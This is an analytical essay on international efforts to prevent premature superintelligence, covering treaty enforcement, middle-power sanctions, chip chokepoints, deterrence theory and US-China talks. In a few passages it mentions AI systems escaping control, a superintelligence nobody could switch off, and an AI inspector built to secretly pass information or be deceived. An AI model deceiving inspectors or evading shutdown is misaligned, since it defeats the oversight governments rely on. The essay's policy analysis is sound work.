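- An outside state or bloc could restrain both sides of a rivalry by keeping each unsure whom it would support. The political scientist Timothy Crawford calls this *pivotal deterrence*.

### From Yudkowsky's essay to a draft treaty

In a 2023 *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, track every chip sold, and make international agreements so that the work didn't move elsewhere. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and wanted allied nuclear powers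 to accept some risk of such an exchange.

A reader of the essay objected that this goes well beyond an enforceable treaty, because countries could be bombed even if they hadn't signed. Yudkowsky's reason for including non-signatories is that everyone lives or dies together, so a country can't confine the danger to itself by not signing.

MIRI later proposed a more cautious version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow, so the red line comes well before an intelligence recursion. Developers could keep running existing AI systems.

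Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but restrained nobody else, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to deter outsiders as well as its own members. Article XII of the draft sets out how:

- *Who may act.* Any member may take "protective actions" against a state or other actor, including one that never signed. The article doesn't require it to get the other members' permission first.
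- *When.* It needs credible evidence that the target is doing, or is about to do, work aimed at building or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Except in an emergency, it has to try other measures first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- *What it may do.* It may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
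- *What it must disclose.* As soon as security allows, it publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- *What happens afterwards.* Other members agree not to retaliate. The treaty's Executive Council reviews the action, and if it finds the attack unjustified it can call for sanctions on the attacker or require it to give up AI hardware.

The public statement would avoid the confusion that anonymous sabotage causes, because the target would know who had attacked it and how to make the attack stop.

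The review is less reassuring because it comes after the attack, and the Executive Council at first consists only of the United States and China. The council needs consensus to send inspectors to a suspected site at short notice. If the same rule applied to reviews, either country could block a finding against itself. Deterrence would then still depend mainly on each country's ability to attack the other, as it does under MAIM. A larger treaty would also bring more false alarms, because any member can act on its own judgement.

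The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it also covers an imminent one. Treating a training run as an armed attack requires an even broader reading. Members could accept that reading among themselves, but a country that hadn't signed would not have agreed to refrain from responding with force.

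Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties usually leave the use of force implicit. They prefer to state it explicitly because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can limit abuse. They admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

### How middle powers might force the issue

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither superpower was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. A separate proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, tries to supply the pressure. The same researchers had concluded in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) that no middle power could reliably deter a superpower by itself. They now suggest that middle powers act together, in these steps:

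1. Countries sign a binding agreement that takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Nobody has to confront a superpower before the group has some leverage.
2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict the AI services they buy from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which limits trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, is one precedent.
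3. If a non-member pursues more dangerous AI research, the penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. It can avoid them by accepting international verification, for example under the terms of MIRI's draft.
4. All members escalate together at points fixed in advance. This makes the response predictable and spreads any retaliation across the group.
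5. In extreme cases, members may claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the most dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.
6. As more countries join, staying out becomes more expensive. If one superpower joined, it could do serious damage to the other, so each would have a reason to join before its rival did.

The economic threshold looks easier to reach than the population one. In *After the Rupture*, Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, proposes a bloc of seven democracies that would represent around 30% of world GDP. His aims are broader than AI, but the figure gives a sense of how much economic weight such a group could have. By a rough count, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan also have about 30% of world GDP, but less than 10% of the world's people. Adding India, which has about 18%, would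 take them past the population threshold. Without India, they would need at least four other large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

India may be hard to recruit. It has signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains alongside the United States, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. Signing doesn't prevent India from joining another group, but it suggests India sees more to gain from working with the United States than from sanctioning it.

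The thresholds also measure size rather than control over AI. The European Union and India could activate the agreement by themselves, without any of the countries that make the most advanced chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could do far more damage to an AI project, but together they have only about 7% of world GDP and under 3% of the world's population. Size matters more in the later stages, when the penalty is the loss of a large market. China would also be unlikely to join a treaty that Taiwan had signed as a state.

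### How much the chip supply chain is worth as a threat

The newsletter post *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints* lists the countries that control the main stages of chip production. The table adds an assessment of whom a cut-off would hurt and why each country might hesitate to impose one.

| Product | Main supplier | Whom a cut-off would hurt | Why the supplier might hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
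| Advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | The United States most; China already has limited access | Needs American help against China |
| Memory chips | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Both | Depends on American protection and Chinese customers |
| Machines that print chips | Netherlands (ASML) | Both, but slowly, because existing machines keep working | Would lose sales, and ASML relies on American parts |
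| Chipmaking materials and equipment | Japan | Both, partly through their suppliers | Depends on American protection |

South Korea's chip trade gives it influence but also makes it vulnerable. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), the country was projected to make over 60% of the world's memory chips in 2025, and more than half of its chip exports in 2024 went to China. If South Korea stopped selling chips, it would hurt both superpowers, but also two of its own largest companies.

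The superpowers also have leverage, since American companies dominate chip-design software and China refines most of the world's rare earths. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that controlling one bottleneck doesn't remove a country's dependence on other bottlenecks. A bottleneck's power also depends on the customer's stock of chips and how long it would take to build a replacement factory.

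Estimates of that time differ. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects the superpowers to develop domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that money and political will can't reproduce decades of accumulated learning. Both may be right, because a superpower would only need enough chips to finish its project, even if they were worse than those from Taiwan's best factories.

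An embargo also leaves a country with the chips it already has, and better software makes those chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose a country would double its stock of chips every year without an embargo. Its effective computing power would grow sixfold a year with new chips and threefold without them. A ninefold increase would take about 15 months without the embargo and 24 months with it. The real delay might be longer, since researchers need chips to find better methods. A delay of about nine months would be useful for negotiations but wouldn't stop the project.

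A coalition that uses this leverage may also lose it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own industry (Bennett School, 2026). In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that they should keep the chip supply chain concentrated because that makes it easier to monitor. An embargo would give the United States and China a strong reason to disperse it. If the embargo failed, the coalition could end up with less control over AI than before.

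A current dispute gives some evidence about how the Netherlands might behave. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales to China of some of ASML's less advanced machines and the servicing of machines already there. It would give allies 150 days to align their own controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026). The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026) and objected on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

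This shows that a middle power can publicly resist Washington on chips. But the Netherlands was resisting a limit on ASML's sales, and the coalition would ask it to accept a much wider one. The Netherlands had also joined Pax Silica in June 2026, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains supported by more than 20 countries, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

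### Whether the members would carry out the threat

Even a coalition with enough leverage would have a free-rider problem, because every country would benefit from stopping superintelligence, including those that did not help. Suppose that ten equal members impose sanctions. Taking part costs each member 3 and raises the chance of success by four percentage points. Success is worth 50 to each. If all ten take part, the chance of success rises by 40 points, which is worth 20 to each member. But each member's own participation adds only 2 to its expected benefit, less than the 3 it costs, so each does better by dropping out.

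The other members could keep the government from leaving by threatening a penalty of more than 1. If the United States then offered it a trade deal worth 5 for leaving, the penalty would have to exceed 6. A more frightened government would need less pressure. If it valued success at 100, its contribution would be worth 4, and it would take part without a penalty unless a superpower rewarded it for leaving.

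The calculation is different for a country with a crucial technology, such as Taiwan. Its participation might raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, an expected gain of 10 if Taiwan valued success at 50. But if it cut off chip supplies to the United States, Taiwan could lose the American support it relies on against a Chinese invasion. It might therefore be the least able to join, even though it could contribute the most. Japan and South Korea have a milder version of this problem, since both depend on American forces.

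The superpowers could also pressure members individually. The German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung cites President Trump's outburst after the leaders of Canada and Britain visited Beijing, and questions whether the great powers would tolerate independent coalitions. The United States can also threaten companies directly. In a report about sanctions over Taiwan, CNAS (2026) notes that foreign companies have a strong incentive to comply with American sanctions even when their own governments have imposed none. A European bank might therefore obey Washington rather than the coalition.

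Middle powers have little in common besides not being superpowers. The Carnegie Endowment expects their differing interests and values to produce shifting groups for particular purposes rather than a united front. In a speech quoted in Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance*, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said they could either combine or compete for the great powers' favour. A coalition against superintelligence would have to stay united while both superpowers offered favours to any member that left.

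One of the researchers behind the middle-power proposal has conceded that its first version didn't deal properly with this pressure, and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. The researcher also thinks the coalition would need governments that were deeply convinced of the danger, because leaders would be hard to buy off if they believed that an American superintelligence would leave their state with no real independence even if everything went well. The argument is sound, but the plan then depends on a change of belief that hasn't happened yet. *Against racing to AGI* gives a more general reason for optimism, which is that cautious countries gain a competitive advantage if the penalty for breaking an agreement exceeds the burden of keeping it.

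Economic penalties may fail when they matter most. The proposal accepts that a superpower that thinks superintelligence is within reach may endure even complete economic isolation for a chance of total victory. The coalition would then have to use force or give up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* doubts that nuclear-armed middle powers could deter a superpower at that point. It calls such deterrence "exceedingly shaky" because their red lines would be hazy and they would have no small first step to take. Britain also depends on American help to maintain its missiles.

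In the later discussion, the same researcher was more hopeful and argued that sanctions could slow the superpowers long enough for middle powers to prepare a serious military threat. This could work if the sanctions start early, when the superpowers have less reason to endure them. But at that stage middle powers also have the least evidence of danger, and so the least reason to bear the cost of imposing sanctions.

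### Why the line has to apply to both superpowers

Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in 24 months and China in 30, and that a coalition embargo would lengthen any project it targets by half. If the embargo applies only to the United States, the American project takes 36 months and China finishes six months ahead. If it applies to both countries, the Chinese project takes 45 months and the United States still finishes first.

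A coalition embargo aimed only at the United States would give it little reason to comply, as would a Russian threat aimed only at American projects. The United States might instead speed up its AI projects or retaliate against the coalition's members, and China would react the same way if the coalition restrained only China.

Identical rules may not slow both countries equally. China already has limited access to advanced foreign chips, so a new ban might lengthen its project by only a fifth, to 36 months. The two countries would then finish at the same time, and the United States would lose a six-month lead. To avoid this, the coalition would have to restrict more of what China still buys, such as Korean memory and servicing for Dutch machines. It would also need to see enough of both projects to judge the effect.

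Crawford's theory of pivotal deterrence concerns a similar problem, in which an outsider, the *pivot*, tries to keep two rivals from fighting. *Book Review by Jeffrey W. Knopf of Pivotal Deterrence* (2006) describes two threats the pivot can make. If a state wants the pivot's help before it attacks, the pivot can threaten to stay neutral. If the state would attack as long as the pivot stays neutral, the pivot has to threaten to support the other side. The pivot must warn each rival suitably without weakening its warning to the other, so Crawford thinks it has to keep both unsure of what it will do.

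A chip embargo resembles the threat to stay neutral that Crawford describes, though Crawford didn't write about AI. An embargo can work while a superpower needs the coalition's chips. If the superpower could build superintelligence without them, the coalition would have to threaten to help the superpower's rival instead, perhaps by sending the chips there. A coalition that wants nobody to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose by carrying out that threat.

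The theory also sets demanding conditions. According to the review *Pivotal Deterrence* (2004), the rivals must fear each other more than they fear the pivot, and the pivot must be at least as powerful as they are. Knopf adds that the strategy is likely to fail if either rival has other useful allies. The United States and China probably fear each other more than they fear any group of middle powers. A large coalition might match either of them economically, but not militarily. In an AI race, a domestic chip industry would have the same effect as another ally, because it would let a superpower manage without the pivot.

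Crawford's cases fit this pattern. Bismarck's Germany kept Austria and Russia from fighting in the 1870s, and the United States helped prevent war between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in the 1960s. In 1914 Britain tried to restrain France and Germany, which both had other allies, by leaving its intentions unclear. This had some effect in the last days of the crisis but didn't prevent the war.

Pivotal deterrence can also start a "blame game", in which each rival tries to make the other look like the aggressor. The middle-power agreement could do the same, since a superpower would gain if the coalition caught its rival first. Each might leak real or invented evidence of the other's secret training runs. Fixed penalties that apply to both would make the coalition's response more predictable, but each superpower would still be tempted to mislead it.

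A group of middle powers that couldn't punish Washington or Beijing might still pass messages between them after suspected sabotage. *Maintaining Nuclear Peace through Third Parties*, in South Asian Voices, describes Moeed Yusuf's theory of "brokered bargaining", which builds on Crawford's work. In this theory, a third party manages a crisis between two regional nuclear rivals.

### Supporting the United States in return for safeguards

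Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It thinks they should help the United States stay ahead of China and ask in return for access to the best AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. To hold the United States to this deal, Forethought thinks they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States breaks it.

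Forethought's proposal is closer to pivotal deterrence than the coalition's plan is, and the threat makes more sense in it. Forethought wants middle powers to remain secure and influential, and Chinese AI could help them do that if the Americans shut them out. The coalition, by contrast, wants to prevent superintelligence, and selling chips to China would bring superintelligence closer.

Forethought also suggests that allies ask for "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy them if the United States built superintelligence and then cut off their access to it. In effect, the United States would agree in advance to a possible maiming attack, but the red line would be the withdrawal of access rather than the development of superintelligence. The allies could do this without missiles or hackers, provided a superintelligent AI couldn't disable the switch. The United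 States would have to accept that a foreign government, or a thief who stole the codes, could wreck its most valuable infrastructure.

As a second safeguard, the United States would build its superintelligence to refuse to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought admits that a truly binding refusal would be hard to verify and would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. A later version of the essay, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, suggests a temporary promise, lasting two years for example. That might protect the allies during the fastest period of software improvement, after which the United States might again depend on their chips.

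*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* rejects relying on a superpower in this way, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower has to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then choose to respect its allies. With illustrative chances of 60%, 70%, 80% and 70%, all four happen about 24% of the time. Forethought's safeguards could considerably improve the chance that the superpower respects its allies. As a reader of the essay pointed out, they do little to help it keep control of its AI, because an agreement with Britain or Japan won't constrain a system that nobody can control.

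Forethought says that middle powers should demand a slowdown if they see the United States heading for total dominance, though it expects that the United States may refuse. Before that point, their help could widen the American lead and give China more reason to attack while it still could. Middle powers that fear American domination more than loss of control over AI may find the bargain worthwhile, but those that mainly fear loss of control would be helping to create that danger.

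### The political conditions for enforcement

Barnett thinks that governments would need credible deterrence to restrain AI worldwide, and that leaders may be unwilling to commit to military action in advance. But leaders worried enough to halt their own country's AI development would probably also be worried enough to stop another country's. This is a good argument about the United States and China, which would give up a great deal by halting. It applies less to a middle power with no leading AI project to halt. Such a country might sign a treaty because it gives up little by doing so, then balk at imposing the first expensive sanction.

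Intrusive inspections are another obstacle, though Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them at nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. A war between the United States and China could rule out cooperation and would give each a stronger military reason to develop AI.

The two main routes to a treaty also depend on different conditions. Barnett thinks an agreement between the United States and China is plausible because each could bring its allies along, and worries that this will become harder if more countries act independently or develop advanced AI. A middle-power coalition needs its members to act independently, at least those allied with the United States. If Japan and the Netherlands will do whatever the United States asks, they can help enforce an American treaty but can't force the United States to sign one.

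In Barnett's classification, governments can reverse a refusal to accept inspections or a failure to enforce the rules, because leaders can change their minds. Creating an AI that could automate AI research would be almost impossible to reverse. Training such a system may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A coalition that waited until such a system existed could cut off a superpower's supply of new chips and still be unable to stop that country from using the chips it already had.

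## What agreement could hold between unequal parties?

An agreement to limit AI has to start from the positions the two states already hold. Suppose the leader has 10 units of capability and the laggard has 6. A *freeze* keeps both where they are, so the laggard stays 4 units behind for as long as the agreement lasts. A *common ceiling* of 10 lets the laggard catch up while the leader waits, so the leader loses its whole lead. A *gradual narrowing* lets both advance, but the laggard advances faster. The table lists the leader's capability first, then the laggard's.

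| Agreement | Today | After four years | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 6 |
| Ceiling of 10 (laggard adds 1 a year) | 10 and 6 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Narrowing (leader adds 0.5 a year, laggard adds 1) | 10 and 6 | 12 and 10 | 14 and 14 |

Narrowing the gap here also raises the most advanced AI from 10 to 14, though it looks like the natural compromise. If loss of control becomes a serious danger at 12, the leader gets there in four years and the laggard in six. Both could stay below 12 if the leader held at 10 while the laggard rose slowly to 8 and stopped. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* points out that major arms-control agreements have usually worked through ceilings, timetables and phased reductions, so negotiators would have models for such a schedule.

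Each state compares an offer with what it expects if there is no agreement. If the laggard thinks an unrestrained race would leave it 8 units behind, a freeze that leaves it 4 behind is an improvement, even if it looks unfair. If the leader thinks racing could end in catastrophe, it might settle for a lead of 1. Any gap between 1 and 8 would then suit both better than racing. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Even if they are right, the two governments would still have to agree on the size of the gap.

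Both parties would also have to keep to the agreement. If the laggard makes a breakthrough and comes to expect that a race would leave it only 3 behind, a freeze that keeps it 4 behind becomes worse for it than no agreement. The leader's estimate can change too. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that Americans who fear that slowing down would let China win misjudge what Beijing can do. A president who agreed with Vagle would see less risk in a pause.

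### The naval ratios of 1922

The best-known unequal limits are in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted less. Japan's limit was 60% of the American one, the same as the laggard's share of the leader's capability in the example above. Japan had asked for 70%, but American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would give way.

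Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure largely because he thought Japan could not afford a race with American industry. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific possessions, including Guam and the Philippines, which made a smaller Japanese fleet much safer in its own waters.

The limits on battleships held for more than a decade, though competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. By 1934 the officers who resented the ratio had gained control of Japan's naval policy. Japan demanded a "common upper limit", and the Americans and British refused. In December Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then secretly built the *Yamato*, a battleship far larger than the treaty had allowed.

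Japan's withdrawal had causes besides the ratio. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations, and its politics had become much more militaristic. But the treaty had no path to parity, so the officers who wanted parity could get it only by leaving the treaty. An AI agreement might last longer if it included a timetable for narrowing the gap, or gave the side that was behind something comparable to the promise about Pacific bases.

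Computing power is probably the closest equivalent in AI to tonnage, because outsiders can at least estimate it. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that American export policy could aim for a fixed advantage in computing power, rather than the largest possible one, by pegging the quality of exported chips to that of China's own. The United States would set this ratio by itself, so China would not have to commit to anything and would have no assurance that the ratio would last.

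The choice of measure matters at least as much as the ratio. The United States has perhaps seven times as much computing power as China, so a 5:3 limit on chips would let China's total more than quadruple if the American total stayed the same. China's best public model already scores over 90% as high as the best American one on Raschka's index, so a 5:3 limit on scores would require the Chinese score to fall. Even a perfectly enforced ratio of chips wouldn't keep the ratio of capabilities constant, because better software gets more out of the same hardware.

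### Threatening to throttle China

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law and philosophy scholars Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, starts from the premise that China will refuse any deal that puts it permanently in second place. The essay came out in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for *pacing*, or slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage China to accept a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle China would be to restrict the chips and rented computing power it gets from abroad.

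The naval treaty partly supports the premise, especially its use of "permanently". Japan accepted second place for fourteen years when the alternative was worse, then rejected it once a different faction took power.

A threat of throttling makes refusing a deal worse for China. If China expects to end up 8 units behind without a deal, and 12 behind if the United States throttles it, a freeze that leaves it 4 behind becomes more attractive. But if China would refuse permanent inferiority on any terms, the threat can succeed only alongside an offer of eventual parity. The United States would then have to use its strongest leverage to obtain an agreement that gave up its lead.

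This would be one-way deterrence if the United States kept racing while enforcing limits on China, but a pacing deal would bind both countries. The threat would be compelling in the RAND study's sense, since China would have to sign something. Once it signed, the United States could still throttle China for breaking the deal, and China would need a way to punish an American breach. Its control of rare-earth refining might be enough. If it weren't, both countries would have accepted the same limits, but only the United States could enforce them.

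China would also have to believe that signing would stop the throttling. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. An administration that wanted to use these limits in bargaining would have to be willing to lift them.

Throttling could also provoke an attack. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which bought about four-fifths of its oil from American suppliers. Japanese leaders expected their reserves to run down within about two years and chose to go to war while they still could. Japan also had wider ambitions in Asia, and it depended far more on American oil than China now depends on American chips. But the embargo created the situation Powell models, in which a state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. A gradual restriction with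 a clear way out would be safer than a sudden one.

Some American analysts doubt that any bargain would last. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure. That policy would make sense if China were certain to cheat, but if the pressure continued whatever China did, China would have no reason to comply.

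### Slowing down without a treaty

Rivals may sometimes slow down without a threat or a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine when this would happen. They model two profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each player can change its speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a player advances at full speed. Whenever the more advanced player is above the threshold, both players risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced player's position, so the player behind adds no danger by catching up.

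The outcome depends on the size of this risk. When it is low, both players race. When it is high, they pace themselves, because if both raced, at least one would do better by changing its behaviour. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each player expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and more patience about future profits both favour pacing.

When the players are unequal, pacing means that the laggard races while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the laggard catches up. Suppose the leader is at 10, the laggard at 6 and the threshold at 8, and that the laggard gains 1 unit a year and the threshold 0.5. If the leader pauses at 10, the laggard and the threshold both reach 10 after four years. The players can then advance together at 0.5 a year without any risk.

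This is a common ceiling that nobody has to negotiate. The leader pauses because it would rather lose its lead than risk everything, so the laggard needn't trust a promise. The arithmetic shows how large the risk has to be for both to benefit. Starting level at the safety threshold, two players do better by pacing together than by racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

Here λ is the effective risk of disaster from racing, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both parties advance at full speed. If safety moves at half speed and profits would grow by 20% a year, pacing is better once the yearly risk reaches about 10%. If safety moves at 80% of full speed, a yearly risk of 4% is enough. The paper gives the formula but not these example figures. Even when pacing is better for both parties, it can fail, because at intermediate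 levels of risk each may race if it expects the other to.

Governments have a reason to race that the firms in this model don't, because a rival government that gets ahead might dominate them. In the model, a rival's progress only lowers a firm's profits. An American president who thought China would use parity to overtake and subdue the United States would be much less willing to wait at 10.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. In a further version of the model, each player sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as happens when a company uses an AI system internally before releasing it. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting. A player that is supposed to advance at 0.5 units a year but secretly advances at 1 gains an eighth of a unit if its rival notices after three months, and a whole unit if its rival notices after two years.

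This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium more stable. But they consider states that choose once without knowing their relative strength, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's players can keep reacting, and the danger is that they react too late. An ideal agreement might therefore reveal a breach quickly without revealing exactly who is ahead.

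### Replacing spies and saboteurs

Under MAIM, how well each state can enforce the line depends on its spies and hackers. An agreement could replace some of their work with tools that both states share.

For *verification*, each state would first declare its data centres and chips. Inspectors would then count the chips, check how much power they used and examine records of what they had run. This would mainly help the state with worse intelligence. In the earlier example, a state that needed four months to notice and stop a recursion would be too late if its rival could reach superintelligence in three. If inspectors noticed the recursion within two weeks instead of two months, the state could stop it in two and a half months, which would be in time.

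Verification wouldn't reveal an undeclared site or give a state any means of stopping the activity it found. It would also leave breakout times unequal, because the United States has more computing power, so equal ceilings wouldn't make both sides equally secure. To give both countries the same warning time, the agreement would have to make the United States stop earlier or keep some of its chips switched off.

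Inspections would probably be riskier for the leader than for the laggard, because the leader's methods are more worth stealing. *AI-assisted inspection* might reduce this risk. An AI system would examine the code and records inside the facility, report only whether the work broke the rules, and then delete everything it had seen. It could also help a state that had few expert inspectors. But the state with better AI might build an inspector that secretly passed it extra information, or find ways to deceive its rival's inspector. The two governments could agree to use an open-weight model that each had studied thoroughly, but the leader might still be able to deceive it, since the leader's unreleased models would be more capable.

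A *joint off-switch* would replace sabotage. For example, AI chips might run only while they kept receiving permits signed by both governments, so that either could stop them by withholding its signature. A country with mediocre hackers and no bombers in range could then stop its rival's project as easily as the rival could stop its project. A false alarm would also do less damage, interrupting computing for a few days instead of destroying a data centre.

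The details would determine whether the switch was equal. If withholding a permit stopped the chips in both countries, the United States would lose about seven times as much computing each day as China, which might make China more willing to use it. If each government could stop only the other's chips, both would be tempted to do so for an advantage. The scheme would also miss chips that lacked the mechanism, including existing ones and any that a state made secretly. China would be suspicious of a switch in American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

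| Tool | Inequality it would reduce | Inequality it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Knowledge of the rival's declared projects | Computing power, breakout time and ability to respond |
| AI-assisted inspection | Expertise, and the leader's greater loss of secrets | Quality of AI, which could help one side deceive the other |
| Joint off-switch | Ability to sabotage and to withstand sabotage | Computing power, and access to chips outside the scheme |

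A government would be rash to replace its spies and saboteurs with any of these tools before testing them. During the transition, the lagging state might want to keep its old means of attack while the leading state demanded that it give them up first. The states could begin with a few data centres each and extend the scheme as it proved reliable.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes an arrangement that doesn't limit AI at all. He calls it *Resilient Equilibrium*, and it has four elements:

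- *Restraint and reassurance.* The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.
- *Intelligence.* The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress in China and elsewhere. It also builds ways to detect misuse and loss of control, and to trace attacks.
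- *Continued investment.* It keeps developing and applying AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- *Resilience.* It hides, disperses and defends its AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it with a first strike. It also prepares the rest of society for AI-related harm, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure and planning how to operate when systems fail.

The last element matters most to Mazarr, because it would give each side the secure retaliation that he thinks MAIM lacks.

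The proposal depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to arrive. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could gain dominance over the other. The more likely danger would be a growing series of separate harms from criminals, terrorists and AI systems that escape control, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent most of these.

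Mazarr writes mainly from the American side, where all four elements look attractive, but they offer less to a country that is behind. An American promise not to attack would protect China from one-way enforcement, and better defences against misuse would help any country. However, China would give up the option a state uses when it can't keep up. It would also have trouble staying even with a rival that had seven times its computing power and was trying to keep its lead. China also has fewer chips to spare for dispersal.

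If Mazarr's forecast is right, a laggard could accept this plan. China might stay a few months behind for decades while its nuclear weapons kept it secure. But in a fast intelligence recursion, China would have promised not to interfere with an American project that the United States had hardened against interference, and it would probably break that promise at the first clear evidence of danger. The plan therefore suits a laggard that is close behind and expects gradual progress, but it would do little to reassure one that is falling further behind.

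It also does little about a loss of control inside the leader's laboratories. A society can prepare for power cuts and hacked hospitals, but it's much less clear how it would prepare for a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. A government that took this danger seriously would still want some limit on what its rival could build.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The talks between the United States and China have so far been about communication. According to CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue after their leaders met in 2023 and held one session in Geneva in May 2024. That November the leaders affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi revived the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes talks between officials just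 before the two leaders' September summit in Washington.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at that summit to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet didn't define an incident. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV he understood that the channel was already running, but *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found in the middle of that month that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

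Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, suggested an agenda for November's US-China AI talks. The two countries would first define serious risks, then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what would happen if one of them didn't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

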